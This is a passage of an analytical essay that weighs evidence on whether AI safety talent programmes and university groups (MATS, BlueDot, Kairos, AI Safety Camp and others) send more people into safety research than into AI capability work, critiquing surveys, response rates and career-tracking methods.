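Her side could answer that such a version would have left AI to companies whose leaders never thought about extinction. The strength of that answer depends on whether careful leadership is worth the extra competition, and the histories give some reason to doubt that it is. Musk invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on it, then helped to start OpenAI after Google bought DeepMind. Amodei started Anthropic because he had lost faith in OpenAI. Each time, distrust of the people already building AI led to another company building it. The three labs are therefore not independent pieces of evidence. If DeepMind had never found its first investor, Musk might not have had a reason to help start OpenAI, and without OpenAI, Amodei might not have started Anthropic.

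Neither side has estimated how much time was lost. Without the introduction to Thiel, DeepMind might have started two years late. If the chance of that was 50% and the delay would have slowed the whole field by six months, the introduction sped up AI by three months on average. If the chance was 20% and the slowdown two months, it sped up AI by about twelve days. Both pairs of numbers are invented, and nothing in the emails or the interviews supports one over the other.

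The histories show that people can go from worrying about AI to building it, and that a few of them can have enormous effects. If even one lab counts as a result of community-building, its impact could outweigh the careers of every student who ever joined a reading group. Because a single case could dominate the total, the record is a poor guide to what a reading group usually does. DeepMind and OpenAI grew out of conversations among investors and founders, years before BlueDot Impact or Kairos existed. Bergal recommends judging community-building one intervention at a time, and by that standard the founding of DeepMind is better evidence about introducing ambitious founders to billionaires than about teaching undergraduates.

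Histories that work backwards from a famous company also leave out everyone whom the same arguments persuaded not to build or fund AI. The computer engineer Wei Dai, for example, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. Nobody knows how many others made similar decisions, because people rarely write about those who decide against starting a lab.

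## What people in the field say brought them there

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) twice asked a few hundred people what had led them to work on catastrophic risks. Many credited a university group or 80,000 Hours. Their answers are fairly good evidence that community-building changes careers, but poor evidence about whether it leads more people into safety or capability research, because the funder mostly questioned people whose work it already valued.

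### Whom the funder asked

The first survey was invitation-only and ran from September to November 2020. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in fields such as technical AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people whose careers seemed likely to do a lot of good. As a rough threshold, advisers should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation if that were the only way to keep the person in the field. Respondents received $200 for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours, and 217 of the 242 people on the list completed it.

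So few people declined that refusals can't have skewed the results much. The choice of whom to invite matters far more, because advisers could recommend only people they had heard of, and some advisers worked for organisations that the questionnaire asked about. Rose (2021) reports in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* that 61% of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. Respondents were also much more involved in effective altruism than the people who answered the movement's general survey that year. Some worked on biosecurity or community-building rather than AI, and many of the younger ones had not yet settled on a subject.

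The second survey, in 2023, had 329 respondents. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, they included employees of AI labs, staff of safety, policy and community-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Bergal's team found them ad hoc, partly through community-building organisations, which mostly know the people they have helped. A researcher who came to AI safety through a PhD supervisor and never attended a retreat was probably less likely to hear from the funder, so the survey may well exaggerate how many people in the field came through the funder's programmes.

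### What they credited

Both surveys included an open question about influences. In 2020, respondents described how they had come to their work, then listed anything since the age of 11 that they thought had made them likely to do more good than siblings or classmates with similar abilities, and picked the four most important items. Open Philanthropy told them to look beyond effective altruism, and some named medical school or a supportive family. Of the 867 answers, between 45% and 50% clearly had to do with effective altruism or related ideas.

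In 2023, 25% of respondents listed a university group among their top four influences, the most common answer. Another 20% named 80,000 Hours, 12% named the effective altruism conferences EA Global and EAGx, and 11% named Yudkowsky's writing. At least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding was named by 60%. That is less surprising than it sounds, because the team funds so much of the field and each person could name four influences.

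Bergal warns that people may have had the funder's programmes in mind because the funder was asking. The 2023 survey gives some idea of how much this matters, because another section listed many influences by name and asked respondents to choose their top four. Lightcone Infrastructure published the results, rounded to the nearest five, in an appeal for donations.

| Influence | People who named it unprompted | People who chose it after seeing the list |
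|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 90 |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 125 |
| EA Global and EAGx | 38 | 70 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 45 |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 60 |

University groups gained about a tenth, 80,000 Hours nearly doubled, and Open Philanthropy more than quadrupled. Most of these numbers should rise, because respondents to the second question were no longer choosing between, say, a conference and their partner or parents, but that change alone would raise them all by about the same proportion. Open Philanthropy had seen the same pattern in 2020, when it ranked first or second among influences listed for respondents and 13th or 15th among those they named unprompted. It advised readers to mostly ignore its own ranking, partly because it could see who had given each answer.

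The unprompted figures are therefore more reliable, and the one for university groups looks the most reliable, since in 2023 it hardly depended on how the funder worded the question. But people who named a group might have entered the field without it. In the 2020 survey, 155 of the 217 respondents had had some contact with a local effective altruism group, so those inclined to credit anything they had taken part in would often have credited a group. Quite a few had founded or run the group that they said influenced them. Some of these organisers said that running it made them more involved, which is plausible, but students who volunteer to run a club are usually interested already.

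In its 2020 instructions, the funder also told people to draw up their lists without worrying about whether something else would have had a similar effect. It asked about that separately, but each mention counts in full in the published percentages either way. Julian Hazell, who makes grants for AI governance at Coefficient Giving, calls a career grant and a fellowship very important to his path, but adds, "I probably would've eventually found my way into AI governance work regardless". On a top-four question he would presumably count as a success for both programmes, although by his own account they mainly saved him time.

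Respondents to the 2020 survey rated how much 34 organisations, authors and meeting places had helped or hindered them. "Slightly helped" counted for one point, "helped" for three and "helped a lot" for ten, with equal deductions for hindrance. The highest scorer got about 40 times as many points as the lowest, and none got more than 10% of the total. Respondents spread the credit much more evenly than in a scenario Rose had thought plausible before the survey, in which a few community-building efforts were over 100 times as influential as the rest. These influences also overlap, so a student who has read Yudkowsky, listened to the 80,000 Hours podcast and joined a club might have ended up in the same job even if any one of them had been missing.

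The results are also old. Bergal says that the 2023 survey mainly measured effects from 2020 to 2022, before most newcomers began encountering AI safety directly rather than through effective altruism. Only six respondents named MATS and five named an online introductory course in AI safety, because both were new. Many of the university groups in the results were probably effective altruism clubs, which spend part of their time on global poverty and animal welfare, so today's AI safety clubs may do better or worse.

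A typical club also isn't much like the ones that earned most of the credit. Open Philanthropy found that respondents in 2020 mentioned 66 groups, but those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44% of all the points that went to groups. Some of the others were much younger, which accounts for part of the gap. But most of the university groups that Kairos supports can't be at those four universities. The Harvard club's success is weak evidence for starting one at a university that sends few graduates into AI research of any kind.

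Even with these caveats, the surveys make it unlikely that community-building has no effect. When respondents could name any influence in their lives, a quarter named a university group. Some of them would have entered the field anyway, and a few may have answered to please their funder, but it would be strange if all 82 were wrong about their own careers.

### Why the surveys missed capability workers

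Rose describes the 2020 survey as "primarily data about success stories". It captured very little about people who started towards this kind of work and then turned away. Advisers would not have recommended a club member for the survey if he took a job training larger models and lost touch with his old friends, unless they thought his job did a lot of good.

Asking safety workers what brought them into the field is what statisticians call sampling on the outcome. It gives the share of safety workers who came through a group, but the dispute is about what happens to the people who join one. The two can differ widely. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, an account of Georgia Tech's AI safety club, estimates that more than 90% of its organisers and engaged members had taken its introductory course. Yet fewer than 20% of the people who took the course became engaged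 members. Anyone who surveyed only the engaged members would overestimate how often the course produces them.

The same gap could hide many people going into capability work. Suppose 1,000 people do safety work, 10,000 do capability work, and university groups have 6,000 former members. The table gives two invented versions of where those members went.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Former members in safety work | 250 | 250 |
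| Former members in capability work | 400 | 40 |
| Former members in other work | 5,350 | 5,710 |
| Share of all safety workers who were members | 25% | 25% |
| Share of all capability workers who were members | 4% | 0.4% |

In either version, a survey of safety workers would show that a quarter of them came through a university group. But in version 1 the groups have sent 400 members into capability work and 250 into safety, while in version 2 they have sent about six into safety for each one into capability work.

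A survey of capability workers alone would be just as misleading. In version 1, only 4% of them would mention a group, because so many people do capability work, and a defender of the groups could conclude that they have almost no effect on who does it. Researchers can tell the versions apart only by starting with everyone who joined a group. Even then, as with any count of jobs, some of the 400 would have gone to train models without a group.

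Respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey could say that an influence had hindered them, and for all but a few influences such answers accounted for less than 10% of the points. This is reassuring about how the groups treated the people who stayed, but it provides very little evidence about capability work, because most of the people who left for it were not among the respondents. Those who did respond might not have ticked "hindered", since people who train models for a living usually think their work is good for the world.

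Some of the people the survey counts as successes may be capability workers. OpenAI scored well in 2020 after the funder weighted each answer by how valuable it expected the respondent's career to be. Open Philanthropy explains that OpenAI's employees tended to get high weights and to say that their employer had increased their positive impact. This was shortly before the departures that led to Anthropic, so some of those employees may have gone on to found a rival lab. Rose's category for miscellaneous AI work combined people who made AI forecasts with lab staff who fitted none of the other AI categories. A critic and the funder could therefore disagree about whether the same respondent counts as a benefit or a harm.

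Bergal expects most community-building programmes to add far more to the supply of people working on catastrophic risks than to the speed of AI development. She may well be right, but her surveys can support only the claim that the programmes add to the supply of people.

### Three careers

Bergal could not publish what people had written in the surveys, so she asked some of her contacts for new accounts of how they entered the field. She picked people who had begun AI safety work within the past five years and whose work already seemed useful, which excludes anyone who went into capabilities. The accounts are still worth reading closely because, unlike a top-four list, they can describe how one step led to the next.

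Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood Research, gives much of the credit for his path there to the Harvard club, a talk with Redwood's chief executive at a retreat, and an internship at Redwood arranged by MATS. If he needed all three, then the club, the retreat and MATS could each fairly claim credit for his whole career, and a funder who added up their claims would count it three times.

Kaufman is vaguer about what he would have done without the club. He imagines he would have been "more depressed and confused." That is believable from a worried student, but he doesn't say what job he would have taken. He might have found AI safety a year later, become a software engineer or gone to a lab, and he probably doesn't know which. The difference matters a great deal for whether the club took anyone away from capability work.

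Gabriel Wu is more definite about how others influenced him. He says that older students kept pressing him to apply for things, which made him much more likely to attend the interpretability bootcamp, and that the bootcamp led to several later steps. He then ran the club himself, so he is partly responsible for some of its later members.

Most people in the field would call Wu's current job at OpenAI safety work, so the club can count him as a success. Someone who thinks safety research at the labs mainly helps them sell their products would count him as a loss. Wu's story can't settle this disagreement, because the two sides differ only about the effects of his job.

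The third account comes from Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS. He became interested in catastrophic risk while studying physics at the University of Queensland and helping to run its effective altruism group, moving from climate activism to models of nuclear winter and then to AI. He ranks the group first among seven influences, ahead of *The Precipice* and a workshop that brought him over from Australia. As a physics PhD student in Brisbane, he was probably not headed for a frontier lab, so his is one of the more convincing cases of a group adding someone to the field. The group's influence also extends well beyond him, because MATS has since trained hundreds of others. Whether that influence is good depends on where they went, so Kidd's career can't settle the question about MATS, just as Wu's can't settle the one about OpenAI.

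The others who attended the same groups are the obvious people to ask next. The weekly Harvard dinners where Wu started were small enough that someone could phone everyone who came. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports that the two clubs had run 13 sections of introductory reading groups and had trouble keeping members at MIT. If each section had six to eight students, as at Georgia Tech, roughly 80 to 100 people took part. Bergal's collection includes a handful of people with Harvard ties, all of whom now work on AI risk.

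### The other members

Kairos has come closest to a systematic search. For its retrospective, it had an AI agent use the records of everyone who had been through its programmes to look for people who now work full-time in AI safety. Staff then checked each match by hand and kept only those at organisations they considered committed to the mission, which Kairos calls a relatively high bar. This produced its figure of around 80 people. The manual checks make the figure believable, and Kairos is probably right to call it conservative.

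But Kairos searched for only one outcome, and it published neither the number of people in its records nor the number who had gone to work on capabilities. The first number must be large, since SPAR alone has grown fivefold under Kairos, to hundreds of people a round. Eighty out of 800 would be a very different result from 80 out of 2,000. The second number would have been easy to collect, because the agent was already looking up where people work. The reader who worried that Kairos would help AI companies move faster got a reply from a university organiser who knows its programmes. The organiser said that Kairos screens hard for people who care about the risks, and thought that it trained far fewer capability researchers than safety researchers, but gave no figures.

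University clubs publish a little more about their members. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative accepted more than 150 people into its introductory courses in 2025–26, had between 50 and 100 active members, and placed more than 15 people in paid fellowships and full-time jobs. That is about one placement for every ten people accepted, although some of those placed may have joined in earlier years. The placements included MATS, Anthropic's safety fellowship and the Georgia House of Representatives. The organisers noticed that nearly everyone who did well had shown an interest in AI safety early on. This could mean that the organisers are good at spotting talent, or that the club mostly helps people who were already heading into the field.

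Much less is known about everybody else. About half of those who started the technical course were still attending at the end, compared with 85% for the policy course. The club also ran study groups on a demanding curriculum in machine-learning engineering, but dropped them because so few people stuck with them. Of about 40 participants, only two still work with the club, and its report covers those two. Some of the others presumably learned very little, but any who finished gained skills that an AI company would pay for, so they are the people a critic would most want to trace.

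The organisers of the University of British Columbia's AI safety club know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety. Josh, one of the organisers, had expected more, given how much interest the club attracted. In UBC AI Safety's *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, the organisers guess that the club played a causal role in at least some of the seven decisions. The count depends on whom they hear from. A former member who applies for a safety fellowship will often ask them for a reference, while one who joins a product team has no such reason to contact them.

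Community surveys reach people whom no organiser has singled out. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which had about ten times as many respondents as the funder's survey that year, 25.6% said that an effective altruism group was among the largest influences on their ability to do good. More named personal contacts (38.7%) and the 80,000 Hours website (37.1%). Many of these people care mainly about global poverty, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Bergal's, but they suggest that groups matter to more people than the few whom a funder has picked out as promising.

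Respondents' answers about work don't show who does capabilities research, because Rethink Priorities sorted jobs by sector, such as for-profit companies, non-profits, government and think tanks. Someone who trains larger models at OpenAI and someone who tests them for dangerous behaviour both work in the for-profit sector. One more question, about whether the respondent's main task is to make AI systems safer or more capable, would have distinguished them.

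Readers of LessWrong, probably the largest open group, also have a survey, most recently the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025). No figures were found on how many of its respondents do safety or capability work. Any such figures would need to be interpreted cautiously, because anyone may take the survey and turnout varies widely. *2023 survey results* lists 3,083 respondents in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 558 in 2023, when the organiser advertised the survey in one place after another to see how many more people would answer. People who stopped reading the forum after joining a lab would be missing, as they were from the funder's surveys.

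There is also no known count of capability workers among any open group's former members. Selective programmes can count more easily because they know exactly whom they admitted, and some ask their alumni about capability jobs. A club often has little more than a mailing list, but it could start with a list of everyone who signed up in September 2022.

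## What programme alumni report

MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. It reports that 72 people, or 46% of those alumni, completed the survey in early to mid 2024. Of these, 49% were working or interning in AI alignment or control (control means stopping a model from doing damage even if it tries to), 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on AI capabilities.

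That comes to about 35 people with alignment jobs, 21 independent researchers and one person working on capabilities. The other 15 or so were doing something else. One was a postdoc who worked on unrelated topics and thought about alignment in spare moments.

The 21 independent researchers are hard to classify. Some had a clear project and the money to pursue it. But one respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years, found living on short-term grants too stressful, and had begun to doubt whether continuing would do any good. Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome". The survey reached people between several months and about two years after they left MATS, and some of the 21 have probably taken ordinary jobs since, perhaps at AI companies.

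### How 7% became 1.4%

MATS originally reported the capability figure as 7%, or five of 72 people. It then noticed that two of the five were outside the survey's scope because they had not completed the programme before the winter of 2023–24. Two of the other three had first replied in September 2024, too late for the data behind the published statistics. That left one person, or 1.4%.

In a note under the report, MATS calculated that adding the two late replies would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. It called that figure misrepresentative because several other alumni had also replied in September or later, and adding only the capability workers among them would inflate the share. The objection is correct but makes little difference. If ten people replied late, the share would be 3 out of 82, or 3.7%. A 46% response rate implies that about 157 people had finished the four programmes. Even if all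 of them had replied and nobody else worked on capabilities, the share would be 1.9%, still above the published 1.4%. The published figure could be right for spring 2024 if the two late repliers changed jobs over the summer, but MATS does not say whether they did.

MATS also published how the three described their work. One was on the "pretraining team at Anthropic", and another did "alignment and pretraining" there. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. It supplies much of the model's raw ability, so almost anyone would call it capability work. The third was at a start-up incubator for defensive technology, working on "AI safety-boosting startups", which few critics would object to. MATS doesn't say which of the three replied in time to be counted, so the one person behind the 1.4% may work on pretraining or on safety start-ups.

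The alignment category has a similar problem. MATS explained that alumni on the safety teams of frontier labs generally ticked "alignment/control", and that some of them also ticked "capabilities". A critic who thinks safety research at the labs mostly helps the labs would want to know how many of the 35 worked there. A reader asked for that number, and MATS replied that the survey data were incomplete and that it was looking up every alumnus separately. Another reader, commenting on the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, had worried that MATS was building a culture that "disproportionately wants to join scaling labs" (frontier labs).

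One respondent's plans show how hard it is to separate safety researchers from capability researchers. The respondent was about to pause a PhD to join an Anthropic team that works on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. The work was meant to inform safety policies at Anthropic and elsewhere, but the respondent also looked forward to gaining experience in "frontier scaling lab engineering", along with career capital and savings. The job is a safety job today, but in five years the same engineering experience could get the respondent onto a pretraining team, and they would still appear as a success in a survey taken in 2024.

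### The alumni who did not answer

Even if the 72 were a random sample of alumni, 1.4% would be a very rough estimate of the share who do capability work. With one capability worker among the 72, the usual 95% interval for the true share runs from almost zero to about 7.5%. If the true share were 7.5%, a random sample of 72 would still contain one capability worker or none about once in 40 tries.

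The 72 respondents chose to answer, so they were not a random sample. About 85 others did not respond, and the result depends heavily on what those people were doing.

| Share of the 85 who did capability work | Capability workers among all 157 alumni | Share of all alumni |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.6% |
| 5% | about 5 | 3% |
| 10% | 9 or 10 | 6% |
| 20% | 18 | 11% |
| All | 86 | 55% |

The last row is not believable, and the two September replies nearly rule out the first, but all the rows in between are believable. Someone who has left the field has little reason to fill in a form from an old fellowship, and someone who now trains models may not want to explain that to the people who paid for their safety training. But alumni with demanding safety jobs may also ignore the survey because they are busy.

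Survey researchers sometimes treat people who reply late as a rough guide to those who never reply. The main round found one capability worker out of 72 people. The late replies came from two more capability workers and what MATS describes only as "several" others. If ten people replied late, 20% of them were capability workers. Two people are far too few to rely on, but they are weak evidence for the lower half of the table.

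The share in safety work is uncertain for the same reason. Fifty-six respondents (78%) reported some kind of alignment work. The true share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents did such work, to 90%, if all of them did. Most alumni quite likely worked in safety, and it is even more likely that safety workers far outnumbered capability workers. If 10% of non-respondents did capability work and half did safety work, the ratio would be about ten to one. That is well below the 56 to one among respondents and closer to the eight to one that MATS later reported from public records.

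MATS could have reached more of these people. *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* describes a summer course that got a reply from every graduate, because students received their stipend only after confirming that they had completed an anonymous survey. That works at the end of a course, when the organisers still hold the money, but they can't use it to learn where people are working two years later. ML4Good asks applicants to commit to follow-up surveys before they are admitted, which extends the obligation somewhat beyond the course. Paying people also works. In 2020, Open Philanthropy offered people $200 each to complete a questionnaire that took about three hours, and 90% responded. At that rate, paying all 157 MATS alumni would have cost about $31,000.

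MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, from cohorts as recent as that summer's. In its analysis, MATS warns that the sample is heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and on a companion page it advises using the results only as an upper bound. The same advice presumably applies to the 2024 survey, which was also voluntary. The 2025 analysis has no column for capability work. It has one for frontier labs, with figures from 50% to 100% depending on the cohort, but these are not a reliable measure of how many alumni work at such labs. For the latest cohort, the analysis lists 94% of respondents at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab, so the frontier lab column, which is not defined, must measure something broader than where people are employed.

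Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, said in 2026 that the organisation was preparing an updated impact analysis, but no such report could be found by early December. The newest official claims are in MATS's recruiting material. Besides its 80% figure for safety and security jobs, MATS counts 446 fellows over four years and says that about 10% of alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. It does not give a response rate or the share of alumni working on capabilities, so these figures are less informative than the older survey, even though they cover many more people.

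### What alumni think MATS changed

The 2024 survey also asked alumni what difference MATS had made, and the published answers are about particular jobs and papers. Of the respondents, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. Only 8% said MATS had contributed nothing to their progress. About half credited better research or technical skills, and 38% credited a credential that employers could recognise.

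The answers about publications look more impressive, but they are hard to interpret. MATS reports that 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or after the programme, most often as a LessWrong post, and that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The 78% must refer to a smaller group than all 72 respondents, since not all of them had published. It also combines respondents who thought their publication was unlikely without MATS with those who chose "possibly", which could apply to nearly any publication. MATS does not report how many gave each answer, and if most chose "possibly", the 78% is very weak evidence that the programme led to more publications.

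Knowing whether a paper would exist without MATS doesn't tell us whether MATS changed its author's career. A doctoral student who writes a paper with a MATS mentor would not have written that paper otherwise, but she might have written a different one with her own supervisor and ended up in the same job. We would learn more by asking what she would be doing now if MATS had turned her down, with capability work as one possible answer.

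Alumni who founded organisations made the strongest claims. One wrote that Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". The founder of Cadenza Labs, another alignment organisation, thought it probably would not have existed in any form. The founder of Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training, guessed that something like its research agenda would have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. These founders know their own histories, and helping to create an organisation with a dozen staff is a bigger effect than placing one person. But founders also tend to be generous with thanks. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn credits a personal grant as well as MATS.

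In the summer of 2023 the MATS stipend was $4,800 a month, and 30% of the alumni who answered the survey said they would have attended unpaid. People who would give up a summer's income to do alignment research are very determined. Many would have applied again, found another programme or worked on the problem in the evenings if MATS had rejected them. Their later jobs in AI safety would then largely reflect whom MATS selected rather than what the programme did for them.

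This is good evidence that selection matters, but we can't use it to calculate how much. Alumni answered after the programme, when they already knew how much it had helped them, and some of them might have hesitated to work unpaid beforehand. Determined people also still need mentors. A physics student in Brazil might be willing to work for free but have no way of meeting anyone who could teach him. And 70% did not say they would come unpaid. Strong selection would also weaken the case against MATS, because the fellowship is less likely to have pushed people into capabilities if they arrived that committed to safety.

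MATS also asked alumni whether the programme had harmed them, which few programmes do. Many answered no. One former machine-learning engineer thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. Another said that without MATS, "I likely wouldn't have gone into technical research", and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better. A third left feeling out of place among AI safety people and lost some interest in the subject. None of the published comments describes MATS leading someone into capability work. But the question's examples of harm were worse job prospects and worse publications, and an alumnus with a well-paid job on a pretraining team would have no reason to mention either.

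### Claims by other programmes

BlueDot Impact made a more complete count for a single course. Its 2022 alignment course received 450 applications and accepted 342 people. In early 2024, BlueDot checked LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blogs for all 342 and sent them a survey. It estimated that 18 had been working on AI safety when they were accepted, and that 123, or 36%, were doing so more or less full time by early 2024.

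BlueDot searched online for everyone it had accepted, so its 36% doesn't depend on who replied to an email. The figure may be a little low, because people who leave few traces online would count as not working on safety. It is less than half of MATS's 78%, but the two can't be compared directly, because MATS counted people who had passed a competitive selection and chose to reply, while BlueDot counted everyone who got into an introductory course.

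BlueDot also made fairly modest claims about its own influence. Of the 105 people who had moved into AI safety, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to, and BlueDot claimed only to have made them faster or better at it. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course. The course cost about £150,000, or £440 a student. If all 20 entered the field because of it, BlueDot paid about £7,500 for each additional safety worker, which is low compared with almost any salary in the field.

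The figure of 20 could still be too high. ChatGPT was released during those two years and drew many people to AI safety who had never taken a course. People who apply for a course on AI alignment also already have some interest in it, whatever they write under career plans. For this reason, Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, later concluded that an organiser can never know which steps people took because of it. That may be too strong, since BlueDot turned away 108 applicants in 2022 and could have looked them up in the same way for comparison.

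The staff published nothing about how many of the 342 participants were in capability work. They had already read every participant's profile, so also counting these people would have added perhaps a day to the project.

The other claims in circulation are shorter.

| Programme | Claim | People behind the figure | Capability jobs given with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | 78% in alignment jobs or independent alignment research | 56 of 72 respondents, from about 157 alumni | 1, with 2 more late replies |
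| BlueDot, 2022 course | 36% working on AI safety | 123 of 342 accepted | None |
| BlueDot, more recently | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months | Not given | None |
| LASR Labs | 90% went on to AI safety or security | Not given | None |
| Talos | 70% of alumni placed | 58 of 83 | None |
| ML4Good, 2026 advertisement | Alumni at six named organisations | Not given | None |

LASR Labs, a research fellowship that takes 12 to 16 people at a time, has published its 90% figure only in recruitment posts. Talos, an AI policy fellowship, gave its figure in an appeal for donations, but it does disclose that it has 83 alumni, so readers can tell that each person counts for more than a percentage point. ARENA, which teaches machine-learning engineering to about 30 people per cohort, publishes full reports with more modest numbers and states their limits. Data on how many ARENA alumni take capability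 jobs would be especially useful, because ARENA mainly teaches engineering skills that frontier labs pay for.

ML4Good's advertisement for its 2026 bootcamps lists the UK AI Safety Institute, the European Commission and MATS among the places where alumni have gone. Each camp has about 20 people, and the list could cover a third of the alumni or only a handful. MATS is also a training programme, so it and ML4Good can both count the same person among their alumni.

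The figures for AI Safety Camp, where volunteers spend several weeks on research projects, are much less impressive but much better evidence. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* identified 8 people out of 101 who had plausibly changed career towards AI safety after attending. In a separate survey, 4 of 24 respondents said that the camp had been pivotal, and another 8 said that it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. Because people with extreme opinions are more likely to respond, Arb also calculated the rate if the camp had been pivotal for none of the non-respondents, which was 4 out of 249, or 1.6%.

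The same survey therefore supports any figure from 1.6% to 17%, depending on what one assumes about the people who said nothing. The camp's organisers commissioned the work from Arb, which disclosed that its directors were alumni with friends in the community. Those ties would be a reason to distrust a glowing result, but this one was lower than most programmes' own claims.

### The 2026 audit

In 2026, Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, examined what 17 talent programmes had published about their results. The programmes included MATS, BlueDot, SPAR, ARENA, LASR Labs, Talos, AI Safety Camp and Anthropic's fellowship. She used AI to find the claims and then checked each figure against the original page.

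None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison with people who did not take part, or set its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, two put caveats next to their headline figure, and one published a full cost per outcome. All 17 reject most applicants and keep their scores and contact details, so Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants who scored just above the admission cutoff with those who scored just below it.

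This fits the individual claims, and it means MATS's is among the best of them. A 46% response rate is mediocre, but readers can do the arithmetic on it, which they can't do with LASR's 90%.

Thomas-Walters also thought that the best-funded programmes tended to publish the least. AI Safety Camp runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and published its external assessment in full, while BlueDot has raised $35 million and doesn't define an "impactful role". Kidd objected that MATS has the most money of the programmes on the list and tries to share a lot of data, which is a fair counterexample. He also thought that AI Safety Camp had paid for an outside assessment because it was struggling to raise funds, and that better-funded programmes had no such incentive. This explains the pattern, but it should worry donors, since it implies that programmes stop producing public evidence once they have secured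 their money.

Kidd's more important reply was that Coefficient Giving has carried out several very detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never released them. He expects that it did the same for its other large grantees. If so, the people who decide on most of the funding know more than the public does. The funder kept paying after looking closely, which is some evidence in MATS's favour. But a funder can decide which of the available grants looks best without estimating what the fellows would have done otherwise. Outsiders can't tell whether the investigations tried to estimate this, or whether they counted capability workers.

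Coefficient Giving has noticed that programmes vary widely in how they monitor outcomes. In August 2026, in reflections on its career grants, it said it was considering a project to set clearer standards. It could start by requiring its grantees to report where all their participants went, including those in capability jobs.

Kidd conceded that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better than one by MATS or its funder. He doubted that many teams were capable, because evaluators would need to understand both AI safety strategy and statistics, and such people are hard to hire. This makes it hard to judge whether a fellow's research reduced the risk of catastrophe, but it matters much less for finding out whether somebody works on a pretraining team, which a careful research assistant could often do in ten minutes.

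He also said that the audit had partly misread the purpose of MATS. He wrote that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to be the only reason each of them gets hired. It therefore deliberately picks the strongest applicants, many of whom would do well anyway. On this view, MATS succeeds if someone enters the field in 2027 instead of 2028, even though a simple count of careers would show no effect.

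Getting people into safety research sooner is a reasonable aim, particularly if there are only a few years left in which that research can matter. If MATS brought 100 people into the field six months early, that would add 50 years of research. But the published evidence for acceleration is thin. In the 2024 survey, 10% said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months, but a paper can appear early without its author's career starting any sooner. A fellowship that makes people better researchers faster will also do so for those who end up training models, and if accelerating safety researchers counts as a benefit, that has to count as a harm.

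ML4Good soon replied that the audit had nudged it into publishing an impact assessment it had already written for a funding application. The assessment included a response rate, an attempt to extrapolate to non-respondents, and a full cost per outcome, and ML4Good had chosen its measures before surveying its alumni. So Kidd was right that better evaluations sometimes go unpublished, and Thomas-Walters that publishing them takes very little effort. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next cohort.

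## Tracking careers from public records

A programme can find out where its alumni work without asking them. Most people in technology have a LinkedIn profile, and researchers put their names on papers, so anyone with a list of participants can look up even those who wouldn't answer a survey. BlueDot did this for everyone it accepted onto its 2022 course. Outsiders usually have no such list, so they have to search LinkedIn for people who mention the programme. That search misses anyone who never listed it or has since deleted it.

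A profile typically gives an employer, a job title and a start date. These are often not enough to tell safety work from capability work, because labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic give the title "member of technical staff" both to people who train models and to people who test them. Even careers advisers who have read the full advertisement can misjudge a job. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI Safety Camp, writes in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* that he complained to 80,000 Hours about several lab jobs on its board. It removed one, a software engineering post on a "human data" team, because the job now looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advertisement. Someone who classifies hundreds of jobs by title alone has less information and will misjudge many of them.

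Some alumni don't fit either category. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers fellows who stayed on after the main programme. In December 2024, within five months of finishing, 33% were doing independent research, 22% were studying for a PhD, 6% were building skills in industry jobs outside AI safety and 17% had not found work. Most had aimed to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had succeeded. A search two years later might find quite a few of them at labs, so the result depends heavily on the date of the count.

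### Clay's 647 profiles

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* covers nine fellowships that could plausibly lead straight to a job. Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni by hand, including 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI, which trains people in AI governance. About 80% of the alumni seemed to be working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits.

A reader asked how many worked for frontier labs and how many of those worked on capabilities. Clay replied that the estimate from the summer had been 4.5%, or around 30 people, excluding anyone explicitly on a safety team. This was most likely summer 2025, since another reader compared Clay's numbers with the total that MATS was advertising for its summer 2026 programme.

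These figures came from a quick exercise that combined AI tools with personal judgement, and Clay advises treating them as a rough indication rather than a conclusion. When a reader was surprised that the safety share was so high and asked for the definition, Clay admitted to having no formal one and "eyeballing it a bit". The profiles also include people who were still in a fellowship, which would raise the safety share if Clay counted them.

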